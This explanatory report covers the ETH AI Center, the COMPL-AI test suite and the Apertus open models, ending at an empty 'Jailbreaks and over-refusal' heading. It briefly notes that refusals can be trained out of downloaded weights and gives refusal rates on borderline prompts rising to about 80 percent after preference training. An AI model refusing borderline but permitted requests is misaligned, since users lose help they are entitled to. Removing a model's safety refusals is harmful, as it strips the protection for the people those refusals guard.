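# The ETH AI Center and the Swiss AI Initiative's open models

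## The ETH AI Center and the Swiss AI Initiative: organisation, fellowships and research

The ETH AI Center, which opened in October 2020, is the central hub for artificial intelligence at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology. It links professors from every department, runs fellowships for young researchers and works with companies. Since December 2023, ETH Zurich and the other federal institute, EPFL in Lausanne, have also jointly run the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that builds large AI models on Alps, a public supercomputer at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. The initiative's best-known product is Apertus, a family of language models that anyone may download. Version 1.0 came out in September 2025 and version 1.5 in July 2026.

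The two universities describe this work as trustworthy, open, sovereign and aligned with published values. A model can have some of these qualities without the others. The centre has used the word "trustworthy" since it opened, but trustworthiness is the hardest of the four to measure.

A language model is a program that predicts text. It reads text as tokens, which are often pieces of words, and computes the probability of each possible next token given the tokens before it, written $p(x_n \mid x_0, \ldots, x_{n-1})$. To write, it picks one of the probable tokens, appends it and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Each version of Apertus comes in two sizes, with 8 billion parameters (8B) and 70 billion (70B). Developers set the parameters in two stages. During pretraining, they run the model over a vast body of text and repeatedly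 adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the token that comes next in the text. This stage gives the model its general knowledge, but the resulting model is built to continue text and may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training then trains it to follow instructions and behave as its developers intend, often with the help of human judgements about which of two answers is better. Researchers call a large pretrained model that others can adapt to many tasks a foundation model.

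### The centre and its fellows

ETH Zurich, in *ETH opens new centre for AI research* (2020), announced a core of 29 professors from seven departments, who specialised in fundamentals such as machine learning, perception and natural language understanding. Andreas Krause, a professor of machine learning, became chairman. The first executive director, Alexander Ilic, had most recently headed the Swiss branch of the American firm Magic Leap. According to DLD's speaker profile *Alexander Ilic*, he had co-founded Dacuda, which Magic Leap acquired in 2017. The centre also joined the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), a network of AI research groups. Krause gave a partly political reason for such ties in a 2021 interview, the ETH Board's *Trustworthy AI requires interdisciplinary collaboration*, saying that Europe can shape AI according to its values only if it leads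 in the technology.

The centre grew quickly. Fourteen months after the opening, the ETH Zurich Foundation, in *Researchers looking into AI* (2021), counted about 102 professors from all sixteen departments, along with 17 doctoral and 8 postdoctoral fellows. In a job notice of May 2026, the ETH AI Center (2026) reported over 120 professors and more than 1,500 associated doctoral students and postdocs. These figures show the centre's reach, but most of these people work in the laboratories of their own departments, so a result from an affiliated professor's group is not automatically a result of the centre. An executive director and a co-director now share the management. The ETH AI Center (2025) advertised the co-director's post in February 2025 to oversee core operations.

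The fellowships are more clearly the centre's own. Fellows have their main office there and pursue projects they propose themselves. For 2026, ETH Zurich offered 5 to 8 doctoral places (*ETH AI Center Doctoral Fellowships 2026*, 2025). Applicants need a finished or nearly finished master's degree in computer science, statistics, physics, engineering or another relevant field, and must meet the university's ordinary doctoral requirements. Pay rises from CHF 73,100 in the first year to CHF 83,500 in the third. Under its 2024 call, the centre could extend a fellowship by up to a year so that the fellow could complete the thesis. ETH Zurich also offered 5 to 8 postdoctoral places, normally for two years, to people who hold a PhD or will complete one at least three months before they start (*ETH AI Center Post-Doc Fellowships 2026*, 2025).

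The ETH AI Center (2020) describes a selection process of up to fourteen weeks in the guidelines for its first doctoral call. Faculty members assess the written applications and a committee draws up a shortlist. In the interview, candidates present a past research project and answer questions about their plans; some also have to solve problems or write a few lines of code. The criteria are mainly scientific, but the committee also considers whether a candidate's interests fit the centre's vision and what the candidate would bring to a second discipline. In 2020 the centre expected to award 10 to 15 doctoral fellowships a year, and the programme is now about half the planned size. At that time one core professor supervised each fellow and a second advised, whereas today two professors from different fields share supervision equally.

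Private money pays for much of this. In 2021, the ETH Zurich Foundation named individual donors and the Heidi Ras Stiftung as funders. IBM Research supports several topics in the 2026 doctoral call, including very small models that handle both images and text.

### What the centre means by "trustworthy AI"

The centre promised "trustworthy, accessible, and inclusive AI systems" in its invitation to the 2020 opening, which the Zurich Hub for Ethics and Technology reproduced. ETH Zurich still used the same adjectives in its fellowship calls five years later, without defining them there. The closest thing to a definition is in the opening announcement, where ETH Zurich wrote that models must work reliably and that their results must be robust, explainable and fair.

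Krause explained most of these terms in his interview with the ETH Board. To illustrate a failure of robustness, he described a sticker on a road sign that a human driver hardly notices but that may cause an image recognition system to fail to detect the sign. In his view, explainability does not require tracing exactly how a system reached its decision, since people give reasons for what they do without knowing which neurons fired. For the road sign, it would already help to know whether the model had relied on the sign or on the background. He was more cautious about fairness, and said that a computer scientist cannot decide alone what a fair decision is.

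His most important argument was that one can assess trustworthiness only for a specific application. A medical recommendation system, for example, must be far more reliable than a film recommender, because its mistakes may kill someone. By the centre's definition, then, an AI system is trustworthy when it is as reliable, robust, explainable and fair as its particular use requires. This is a sensible engineering definition, but it cannot be used to judge a general-purpose language model until someone specifies what the model is for.

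Others define trustworthy AI differently. Alessandro Curioni, the head of IBM Research in Zurich, told the ETH Zurich Foundation that trust depends on fairness, transparency, explainability and privacy. The World Economic Forum's *Scaling trustworthy AI* (2026) extends the idea to standards and governance that work across countries, and counts Krause's seat on a United Nations advisory body on AI as part of ETH's contribution.

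AI safety, meaning the prevention of severe harm from advanced systems, is a different aim. Its concerns include models that help someone build a biological weapon and systems that escape their operators' control. The two aims overlap on robustness, since a model that a clever prompt can derail is neither trustworthy nor safe. But a chatbot could explain reliably, clearly and without bias how to grow a dangerous pathogen, and a credit-scoring program that discriminates against immigrants is untrustworthy without threatening a catastrophe. In 2021 Krause said he worried more about unreliability, discrimination, and people using current technology blindly or abusing it than about nightmares inspired by films and novels. He also thought machines were very far from generalising across domains as people do. That judgement has quickly become dated, which weakens any case for leaving severe harm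 out of the definition.

The example ETH Zurich presented at the opening fits the centre's definition fairly well. Researchers at the university had worked with doctors on an app that uses four indicators to predict jaundice in newborn babies 48 hours before the first symptoms. About 60 percent of newborns show symptoms of jaundice, and the disease becomes critical in roughly a tenth of those affected. The app has a specific use, and with only four inputs, a doctor can see what a prediction is based on. In its announcement, the university gave no error rates and no comparison between groups of babies, so the app's reliability and fairness remain unclear. The work predates the centre, so the credit belongs to an ETH laboratory rather than to the centre's funding.

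*Talent for advanced AI* (Rietz, 2025) profiles two of the centre's doctoral fellows funded by the Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German charity. One of them, Paola Malsot, works on spatial transcriptomics, a technique that maps which genes are active where in a tissue sample. Doctors could use such maps to understand how a tumour interacts with the immune cells around it, but the measurements are noisy, and an artefact that nobody catches can lead to a false conclusion about the tumour. Malsot develops methods that find and correct these artefacts.

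Riccardo De Santi's project is harder to classify as trustworthy AI. De Santi steers generative models, which produce new examples of the kind they were trained on, towards results that maximise a mathematical measure of surprise, in the hope of finding new catalysts, drugs and materials. A model is usually most reliable close to its training data, and this method deliberately moves it further away, so the results have to be checked in a chemistry laboratory. The project may be excellent science, but trustworthiness is not its main merit. The centre's fellowships evidently cover AI research in general, with trustworthiness as one theme among many.

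### COMPL-AI: turning a law into tests

The most direct attempt at ETH to measure trustworthiness came from outside the fellowship programme. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) translated the European Union's AI Act into tests for language models in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They worked at ETH's computer science department, at INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia, and at LatticeFlow AI, a company that grew out of ETH. LatticeFlow also has a personal link to the centre through Krause, who co-founded it (Falling Walls, *Andreas Krause*).

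The team began with the six ethical principles behind the Act:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- social and environmental well-being

The Act also names accountability but does not define it. Robustness, explainability and fairness, which are all in the centre's definition, appear here too, so COMPL-AI is a fair test of whether anyone can measure them.

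For each principle, the researchers extracted the legal requirements and restated them as technical ones. The requirements depend on how a system is used, a problem Krause had raised. The Act puts the strictest duties on high-risk systems, such as those in education or critical infrastructure. It puts separate duties on general-purpose models, with extra ones for models that pose "systemic risk" because of their particularly high capabilities. The same language model can fall under several of these categories once a company builds it into a product. Guldimann and colleagues therefore collected all the requirements and tagged each with its category, so a hospital and a games company can use different parts of the same suite.

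Next they searched the research literature for benchmarks, or standard scored tests, that match the technical requirements. The suite contains about 27 of them, according to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024). One robustness test gives a model a short passage with a yes-or-no question, then a slightly edited version with a different correct answer, to check whether the model changes its answer. Another gives the model simple rules and checks whether it still follows them when a user tries to persuade it not to.

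Some requirements were hard to turn into technical tests. The Act requires "appropriate traceability and explainability", but the researchers found no suitable tools for measuring a language model's explainability and no way to determine how much is appropriate. The suite also has no technical benchmark for human agency and oversight. This is a large gap, though perhaps an unavoidable one, since oversight depends on the people and procedures around a model.

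The team ran the suite on 12 prominent models, and none fully met the requirements. Smaller models generally scored poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all of the models struggled with diversity, non-discrimination and fairness. Guldimann and colleagues suspected that developers had concentrated on capabilities and neglected everything else. They also criticised the benchmarks, which were thorough for capabilities but often simplistic and brittle for areas such as privacy, so a good privacy score was weak evidence that a model protected privacy. They stressed that COMPL-AI is not an official audit tool and that its results have no legal force. The finding that no model fully complied therefore describes scores on these tests, for which the Act sets no pass mark.

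INSAIT (2024) announced the free release of the framework on 16 October 2024, and LatticeFlow has used it since. Early in 2025 the company tested two small DeepSeek models. DeepSeek had made them by distillation, training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B on the outputs of its own larger model, R1. They came last on the leaderboard for cybersecurity, according to eeNews Europe's *LatticeFlow AI finds EU AI Act compliance gaps in DeepSeek models*. LatticeFlow added in its Business Wire press release, *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models*, that they fell short on bias but did very well at avoiding toxic language. These results don't show how DeepSeek's full-size models would perform. LatticeFlow also stands to gain commercially when companies worry about compliance, though anyone can rerun the tests because the code is open.

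Aithos LARA, a benchmark from a different group, had a similar main result in May 2026. It tested 12 newer models on more than 3,000 scenarios under the AI Act and EU data protection law, and none fully complied. ActuIA, a trade publication, reports compliance rates of about 54% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and about 10% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A gap that wide between two leading developers may reflect the choice of scenarios as much as the models.

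No court or regulator will soon settle whether COMPL-AI's interpretation of the law is correct. The requirements that the suite interprets were aimed mainly at high-risk systems, and the EU has moved the deadlines for many of those systems to 2027 and 2028, as the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

### The Swiss AI Initiative

ETH Zurich and EPFL founded the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 to build their own models using the Alps supercomputer. Cyber Valley's *ETH Zurich launches joint initiative for trustworthy AI* describes the aim as developing "transparent and reliable" AI. The ETH Zurich Foundation described the goal as language models that give comprehensible results and meet legal, ethical and scientific requirements.

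The two universities supply most of the scientists and make the decisions, and CSCS, a unit of ETH Zurich, runs the computer. CSCS staff also help build the models. Anchisi (2026), in *Apertus partners with Proton's Lumo AI assistant*, describes the Apertus team as researchers from all three institutions. A steering committee sets the strategy and allocates resources. The Swiss AI Initiative lists the committee's voting members for 2026 as Krause, Ana Klimovic and Siddhartha Mishra for the ETH AI Center, and Martin Jaggi, Pascal Frossard and Antoine Bosselut for the EPFL AI Center. With three votes each, neither university can outvote the other. Joost VandeVondele of CSCS attends as an observer, so CSCS has no vote on who uses the computer.

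The Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) followed about a year after the Initiative. Through it, the ETH AI Center and the EPFL AI Center jointly lead the national effort. In February 2025, the ETH AI Center called large foundation models its flagship project. In practice, the Initiative is the research programme and SNAI is the institution around it. SNAI also awards starting grants in the form of computing time. The ETH AI Center runs that scheme from the call for proposals to the final decisions, according to ETH Zurich's job notice *Academic Programs Lead*. The ETH Board, which governs both universities, committed CHF 20 million to SNAI for 2025 to 2028. That is a small sum for frontier AI, and SNAI could not do much with it without the computing time on Alps, which it receives in addition.

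Language models are only part of the research. The Swiss AI Initiative also lists groups on the theory of foundation models, on models that combine text with images and other data, and on the software and hardware for training at scale. Alexandre Alahi, Marc Pollefeys and Robert Katzschmann, who work on autonomous vehicles, computer vision and robotics, lead an applied area. Two groups work on topics closer to AI safety than anything in the centre's definition of trustworthiness. Elliott Ash and Caglar Gulcehre lead work on aligning AI with human values, and Carmela Troncoso and Florian Tramèr lead work on security, privacy and red teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. EPFL has its own postdoctoral fellowship under the Initiative's name. It lasts up to two years, and fellows must work with at least two EPFL laboratories. EPFL gives 9 November 2026 as the submission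 deadline for the third call.

### Alps, GPU-hours and energy

Alps contains more than 10,000 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. Each includes a graphics processor (GPU), which performs many calculations in parallel. Researchers measure their use of the machine in GPU-hours, and one GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. In 2025 the two universities said the Initiative's allotment was over 20 million GPU-hours a year. That is roughly a fifth of what Alps could deliver running continuously.

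Pretraining uses up such an allotment quickly. In the Apertus 1.0 technical report, the team estimated that pretraining the 70B model takes about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, or nearly 9 million GPU-hours. Visiting researchers at EPFL can apply for a follow-up grant of up to 50,000 GPU-hours, which would sustain that run for about twelve hours.

At an assumed 560 watts per chip, those 9 million GPU-hours amount to about 5 GWh of electricity, or what some 1,100 Swiss households use in a year at 4,500 kWh each. The figure is calculated from running time and power rather than metered. It excludes cooling, the smaller 8B model and the experiments before the main run.

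For Apertus 1.5, the production runs that the team logged used about 1.1 GWh. This figure excludes trial runs and any production runs missing from the logs, so the new version's total energy use was higher, and not necessarily a fifth of the old version's.

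## What "fully open" and "compliant" mean in Apertus

The Swiss AI Initiative trained Apertus 1.0 from scratch on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages. About 40 percent of the text is not in English (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*). The number of languages in the training data is little evidence of how well the model handles each one. Most of the non-English text comes from FineWeb-2, a public collection of web pages. Russian, Mandarin Chinese and German supply more than a third of its documents, while the languages outside the top 40 together supply 2.4 percent. The project has also released 16 smaller models under the name Apertus Mini.

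The Apertus team built version 1.5 by continuing to pretrain the finished 1.0 models, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners*). The 70B model received only half its planned tokens because the team wanted to free computing time for the next Apertus. The new data include images and audio, which the team converts into tokens. An image of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, and a minute of audio becomes 2,400. The models accept images and audio but answer only in text. Version 1.5 also has an optional thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its context window, the amount of material it can take in at once, is 262,144 tokens, four times the old limit.

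### Degrees of openness

People can use a closed model only through its developer's app or programming interface. An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, comes with its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and modify it. Its developer may still keep the training data and methods secret. Xu and colleagues call a model fully open if its developers publish its weights, data, code, recipes and values. The recipes are the settings and the order of the training stages. The values are the Apertus charter, a set of principles for the models' behaviour.

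Hernández-Cano and colleagues credit the Allen Institute for AI, EleutherAI and others with releases of this kind before Apertus, and claim only to be the first to train a fully open model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens.

The team publishes a list of public datasets with exact versions and licences, along with the scripts that filter and mix them. An outsider has to use these to rebuild the training set. During work on version 1.5, an automatic clean-up on Alps deleted some of the prepared data, and the team could regenerate every lost dataset from its script. An outsider may have a harder time because some image datasets are only lists of web addresses, some of which no longer work.

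The reports also describe mistakes. The team discarded its first 1.5 run on the 8B model, partly because the text mixture had lost its best English web pages, mathematics and code without anyone noticing. The files were scattered across personal directories, and nobody had a complete list. Companies rarely publish such details, which are useful to anyone who wants to repeat the work.

Two features of the release fit the label "fully open" less well. One is the download gate. To get the weights from Swiss AI's *Apertus-v1.5-8B* page, a user must log in, accept both the Apache 2.0 licence and a usage policy, and share a username and email address. Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. The usage policy adds conditions, and a purist would say that open-source software may not restrict what people do with it. The gate lets the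 team send updates to people who run the model. It doesn't limit what people can learn about how the team made the model, so it is a small departure from full openness.

The use of other developers' models in training is more serious. For version 1.0, five Llama and Qwen models generated candidate answers for the last stage of post-training, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also sorted the prompts into controversial and uncontroversial ones. For version 1.5, Kimi, Qwen, Gemma and MiniMax models generated worked reasoning for training. A pool of 24 models generated candidate answers, and a large Qwen model scored them. The team publishes these answers and scores, but outsiders cannot inspect the Qwen model's training data, so they cannot trace why it scored one answer above another.

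This also weakens the team's control over its sources. If a newspaper refuses AI crawlers and the team deletes its articles, a Qwen model trained on those articles may still repeat their contents in an answer that the team then uses to train Apertus. The amount is probably small compared with trillions of tokens of web text, but it is hard to measure without access to Qwen's data. Traces of other models do get into the training data. Xu and colleagues found the name of another model, EuroLLM, in answers from one dataset and had to regenerate them. Apertus 1.5 still sometimes names the wrong company as its maker, and they think this comes from machine-written text on the web.

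Apertus is thus fully open about its own training, while some of its training material comes from models that are not.

### Retroactive opt-outs

A website can use a file called robots.txt to tell automated crawlers what they may not collect. Developers who respect these files usually check them only at the time of the crawl. If a newspaper blocked AI crawlers in 2024, its articles would remain in every crawl from earlier years. The Apertus team applied refusals to old crawls too:

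1. They ranked web domains by how much text each contributed, and took the top million for English and the top million for other languages.
2. They fetched the robots.txt file of every domain they could still reach, as it stood in January 2025.
3. They looked for blocks against the AI crawlers of eleven organisations, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Common Crawl. A single block was enough.
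4. They deleted the domain's blocked content from all crawls between 2013 and 2024.

The filter removed about 8 percent of the English tokens and 4 percent of the multilingual ones. Step 3 goes further than website owners' stated restrictions require, because a site that has blocked only OpenAI has not strictly refused a Swiss university.

Other parts of the procedure favour the developers. If a site had no robots.txt file, or had gone offline, the team treated its pages as usable. The team checked only the largest domains, so the filter would miss a recent refusal by a small blog. Whoever runs a website controls its robots.txt file, so a journalist or photographer whose work appears on someone else's site cannot use the file to opt out.

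The amount of image data kept depends heavily on treating silence as consent. When Xu and colleagues applied the exclusion rule to the web-page portion of MINT-1T, a huge public dataset of web pages with their pictures, they lost about 2 percent of the material. They also considered a strict allow-list, which would have kept only pages from domains already in their robots.txt database and removed about 96 percent. Even the allow-list would not have involved asking permission, since it only requires that someone has looked at the site's robots.txt file.

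The opt-out filter cannot work for some images. Images are often stored on a hosting service rather than on the website that displays them, and some datasets record only the host's address. Others record only the name of an older dataset. In both cases, the team cannot identify the website whose opt-out would matter, so it notes that opt-out filtering is technically unavailable and does not treat the hosting service as the owner.

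"Retroactive" opt-outs also don't undo earlier training. If a publisher opted out in 2026, the team could remove its pages from the new data for version 1.5, but that version starts from the weights of version 1.0, which were already trained on those pages. To remove their influence, the team would have to retrain from an earlier point. Requests to delete personal data or copyrighted text raise the same problem. Swiss AI tries to meet them by updating its data filters and promises new weights at least twice a year, but it provides no filter on the model's output in the meantime.

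### What compliance costs

Respecting opt-outs seems to reduce a model's general ability only slightly. Fan and colleagues, who include members of the Apertus team, tested this in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) by training models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without pages from sites that had opted out. They called the difference in performance the "data compliance gap". The gap was close to zero for general knowledge, but performance in specialised fields such as biomedicine fell when they excluded the major publishers. These were small models, and the result reflects the opt-outs of January 2025. The gap will grow if many more good sites opt out.

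Licence restrictions reduced performance more. For post-training, the team accepted only datasets whose licences allow redistribution and commercial use. Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the licence filter on Tulu 3, a popular instruction dataset, and reported that it lowered the average score by 5.8 percent. On one strictly scored version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell by about half, from 0.513 to 0.253. Part of that drop may be due to answer format, because the score fell less, from 0.538 to 0.391, when the same test was scored another way. The team accepted the loss for the sake of responsible development.

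### The Goldfish loss

Even a model trained on permitted data may infringe copyright or reveal private information if it recites that data word for word. A developer could train a chatbot to refuse requests for this text, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusals with further training. The Apertus team therefore tried to prevent memorisation during pretraining, using a method called the Goldfish loss.

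A loss is a number that measures how badly a model predicts its training text, and training adjusts the parameters to make it smaller. The Goldfish loss leaves some tokens out of the calculation:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{i=1}^{L} G_i \log P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

$\theta$ is the model's parameters, $L$ is the length of the passage, and $P_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct token $x_i$ given the tokens before it. $G_i$ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if the method skips it, and $|G|$ is the number of tokens that count. In ordinary training, $G_i$ is always 1. The model still uses a skipped token as context for predicting later ones, but it is not trained to predict that token at that point.

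Apertus skips one token in 50, or about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens. A fixed formula called a hash turns a window of 50 tokens into a number that determines whether to skip, so identical copies of a passage have identical gaps. If the choice were random each time, a second copy would fill the gaps left by the first.

A 500-token passage has about ten gaps. If a model has memorized the rest of the passage and has a 50 percent chance of guessing each missing token, its chance of reciting the whole passage is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in 1,000. The 50 percent is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the missing tokens are easy to guess, at 90 percent each, the chance rises to about one in three.

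To test the method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the pretraining data. Each passage appeared between 1 and 128 times. The team then gave the model the beginning of a passage, between 50 and 5,000 tokens long, and compared the 500 tokens it generated next with the original. They used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much of the original reappears in the right order, so it also detects copies with a few wrong words. The 70B model reproduced almost nothing, scoring 0.188 on passages that appeared 128 times and 0.178 on passages that weren't in its training data.

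Repetitive loops could also have caused these low scores. The model tended to fall into them when it always picked the most probable next token, and looping text doesn't resemble the text of a book. The team repeated the test with some randomness in the choice of tokens, which largely stopped the loops, and the scores hardly changed. In a separate experiment, they trained smaller Llama-style models with and without the Goldfish loss. The method kept recitation low without hurting performance, although the 8B model still memorised slightly more at the highest numbers of repetitions.

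The method failed on 22 of 10,672 test passages, which scored 0.7 or higher and all came from famous works such as Keats's poems, Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. The web holds many copies of these texts with small differences in layout. A single extra line break changes the hash, which moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy the words that are hidden in another. These works are out of copyright, but popular song lyrics and widely copied news stories also exist online in many slightly different versions, and their owners are among the most likely to sue. The Gutenberg passages are an easier test than such lyrics and stories would be, because the model saw most of the passages in identical copies.

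### The EU AI Act

The word "compliant" refers above all to the European Union's AI Act, which applies to a Swiss developer that offers a model on the EU market. Article 53 sets four main duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build the model into their own products
- have a policy for respecting EU copyright law, including machine-readable opt-outs
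- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content

The Act exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The copyright policy and the public summary are still required. It is debatable whether a model with a separate usage policy counts as free and open-source under the Act. This matters less for Apertus because the technical reports already contain much of what the exempted documents would. The team also published transparency documentation with version 1.0, using the EU's template, and Swiss AI offers documentation for the AI Act and its code of practice with version 1.5.

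The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk". The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes such a risk when training takes more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so for the 70B model of version 1.0:

$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

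Hernández-Cano and colleagues made a more detailed count and got $6.74 \times 10^{24}$. Swiss AI reports 17 trillion pretraining tokens for the 70B model of version 1.5, which raises the rough estimate to about $7.1 \times 10^{24}$. Both versions are below the threshold, but not by much. Training the same 70B weights on another five to seven trillion tokens would take them over it. The European Commission can also change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

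### Who has checked?

The project's website carried the slogan "Compliant at Scale" in June 2026, but by November it had changed to "Responsible at Scale". Neither slogan determines whether the models comply with the law, but the new one is easier to defend because a court can find that a model isn't compliant.

The Act does not require a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before its release, so a provider first judges its own compliance. Accordingly, Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they designed their filtering to yield models that comply with the Act's data provisions. For a legal assessment under Swiss law, they refer to an article by David Rosenthal and Livio Veraldi of the law firm Vischer. Both lawyers are listed as advisers to the Apertus project, so their analysis is not an independent check. A test suite like COMPL-AI could not establish compliance either, because it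 scores a model's answers, while these duties concern data and documents.

The claim of compliance therefore rests on the project's own account, though outsiders can check far more of that account than they could for a closed or open-weight model. A publisher who opted out before January 2025 can rebuild the text data and search it for its pages, but a photographer whose picture remains only under a hosting service's address has no comparable way to check.

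## How Apertus is aligned with a published charter, and how safe it is

The Apertus charter first appeared as the Swiss AI Charter, which Hernández-Cano and colleagues published as an appendix to the 1.0 report. Most developers don't publish their alignment data and objectives, so users can't tell whether a model's behaviour is intended. With Apertus, an organisation that dislikes a principle can find it, change it and retrain the model.

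The 1.0 report also identifies nine classes of risk for a Constitutional Harms Test. They include enabling discrimination, responding inadequately to self-harm, failing to correct dangerous misinformation, putting abstract considerations above human safety and, in a distinctly Swiss addition, undermining humanitarian or international efforts.

Martin Jaggi of EPFL, one of the project's leads, told the IT company ti&m before the release of version 1.5 that commercial providers should not decide on their own how AI reflects human values. He called for a public discussion involving a much broader part of the population, and hoped Apertus could help bring it about. The same objection applies to a university that adopts a charter on everyone's behalf, although publishing the charter at least lets critics read it.

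For version 1.0, the team used a classifier for ideological sensitivity to sort prompts into standard and controversial topics, then aligned the model on each group separately. Most people will agree on which of two explanations of how a vaccine works is better, but choosing between two answers on whether Switzerland should join the European Union may just mean picking a side. For version 1.5, the team instead trained the model first for general quality and then, in a separate stage, for the charter.

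### Preference training

Before either of these stages, the 1.5 models learn from about 3.7 million example conversations in supervised finetuning. Only about 16,000 of these show refusals for safety reasons. Reinforcement learning follows, mostly on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, such as maths problems.

Preference training then uses pairs of answers to the same prompt. The current 8B model writes 12 answers, a judge model (Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B) scores each for helpfulness, and the software pairs the best with the worst. The method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO), and in its standard form it minimises this loss:

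$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ the better answer and $y^-$ the worse one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely and the worse one less likely, relative to the starting point. $\beta$, which the team set to 0.1, controls how close the model stays to that starting point.

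On the 70B model, this procedure alone produced short, brittle answers, so the team first trained the model on a fixed set of about 246,000 pairs, written by other models and scored for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The team then ran the procedure with eight answers per prompt.

Xu and colleagues justify scoring only helpfulness by showing that scores for the four qualities correlate at between 0.64 and 0.75, even after removing the effects of the prompt and of the model that wrote the answer. That makes the shortcut a reasonable way to save computing time. But the correlation between helpfulness and truthfulness was 0.64, which leaves more than half of the variation in truthfulness unexplained, so this judge will sometimes give a high score to an answer that looks useful but is wrong.

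### The charter stage

The last stage is called self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO). In an invented example, a user writes, "My neighbour's dog barks all night. What can I feed it to make it ill?" The answers and numbers below are also invented.

1. The model answers: "I can't help with that."
2. A judge model receives the answer together with the charter and writes feedback. It might approve of the refusal but object that the user still can't sleep, and suggest talking to the neighbour or contacting the local authority.
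3. The software adds this feedback to the original prompt and runs the same model again as a "teacher". The teacher doesn't write a new answer. It goes through the old one and computes which token it would have expected at each point. After "I can't help with", the model originally gave "that" a probability of 80 percent. With the feedback in view, it gives "that" 30 percent and "hurting" 50 percent, because it is now heading for "hurting the dog, but here is what you can do about the noise".
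4. Training moves the model's original probabilities a little towards the teacher's. The model sees only the user's prompt this time, so it has to learn to answer as if it had already received the feedback.

In symbols, the model reduces the following quantity, where $y$ is its answer, $f$ is the feedback and $\pi_T$ is the teacher:

$$\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\;\|\;\pi_T(\cdot\mid x, f, y_{<t})\right)$$

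KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they match. To save work, the team compares only the 64 most important tokens at each position and groups the rest together.

The stage used only 8,354 English prompts about safety and values, and took two hours on 128 chips, or 256 GPU-hours. This makes it fairly realistic for others to retrain the model on different values, as promised, at least for the 8B model.

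The judge in this stage was again Qwen3.6-27B. The team also tried letting Apertus criticise its own answers, which worked better for the charter. The resulting model won 73.2 percent of comparisons, against 67.4 percent with Qwen as the judge, but it lost roughly 3 percent on mathematics, so the team chose Qwen. Qwen's training data are not public, unlike the principles it applies.

Of the released models, only the 8B went through this stage. In early trials, SDPO made the 70B model worse at mathematics, so the team left it out. After the release, they traced the problem to an inconsistency between the preference and charter runs in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. With that fixed, SDPO raised the 70B model's charter score by 2.4 percent and its coding score by 1.1 percent, and lowered its chat score by 1.2 percent.

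The table gives the charter scores after each stage and the share of borderline prompts the model refused. All figures are percentages. The borderline-prompt test is described below.

| After this stage | 8B charter score | 8B refusals | 70B charter score | 70B refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised finetuning | 33.4 | 3.6 | 41.7 | 2.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 34.3 | 7.6 | 50.9 | 24.7 |
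| Preference training | 56.8 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 67.6 |
| Charter stage | 66.7 | 81.5 | not in release | not in release |

By this measure, the 70B model follows the charter better than the 8B model, even though only the 8B model went through the charter stage. Preference training accounted for most of the improvement, adding 22.5 points at 8B and 21.3 at 70B, although its judge scored general quality rather than agreement with the charter.

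One explanation is that a good answer usually follows the charter anyway. Another is that the charter score partly measures general polish. The score is the percentage of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer, corrected for length, so 66.7 doesn't mean that the model follows two thirds of the charter. The charter stage also raised the 8B model's score on AlpacaEval, an ordinary chat test, by 10.0 points, almost exactly as much as it raised the charter score. The team consulted both scores during development. A better test would use prompts for which the charter and ordinary helpfulness call for different answers.

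### Jailbreaks and over-refusal

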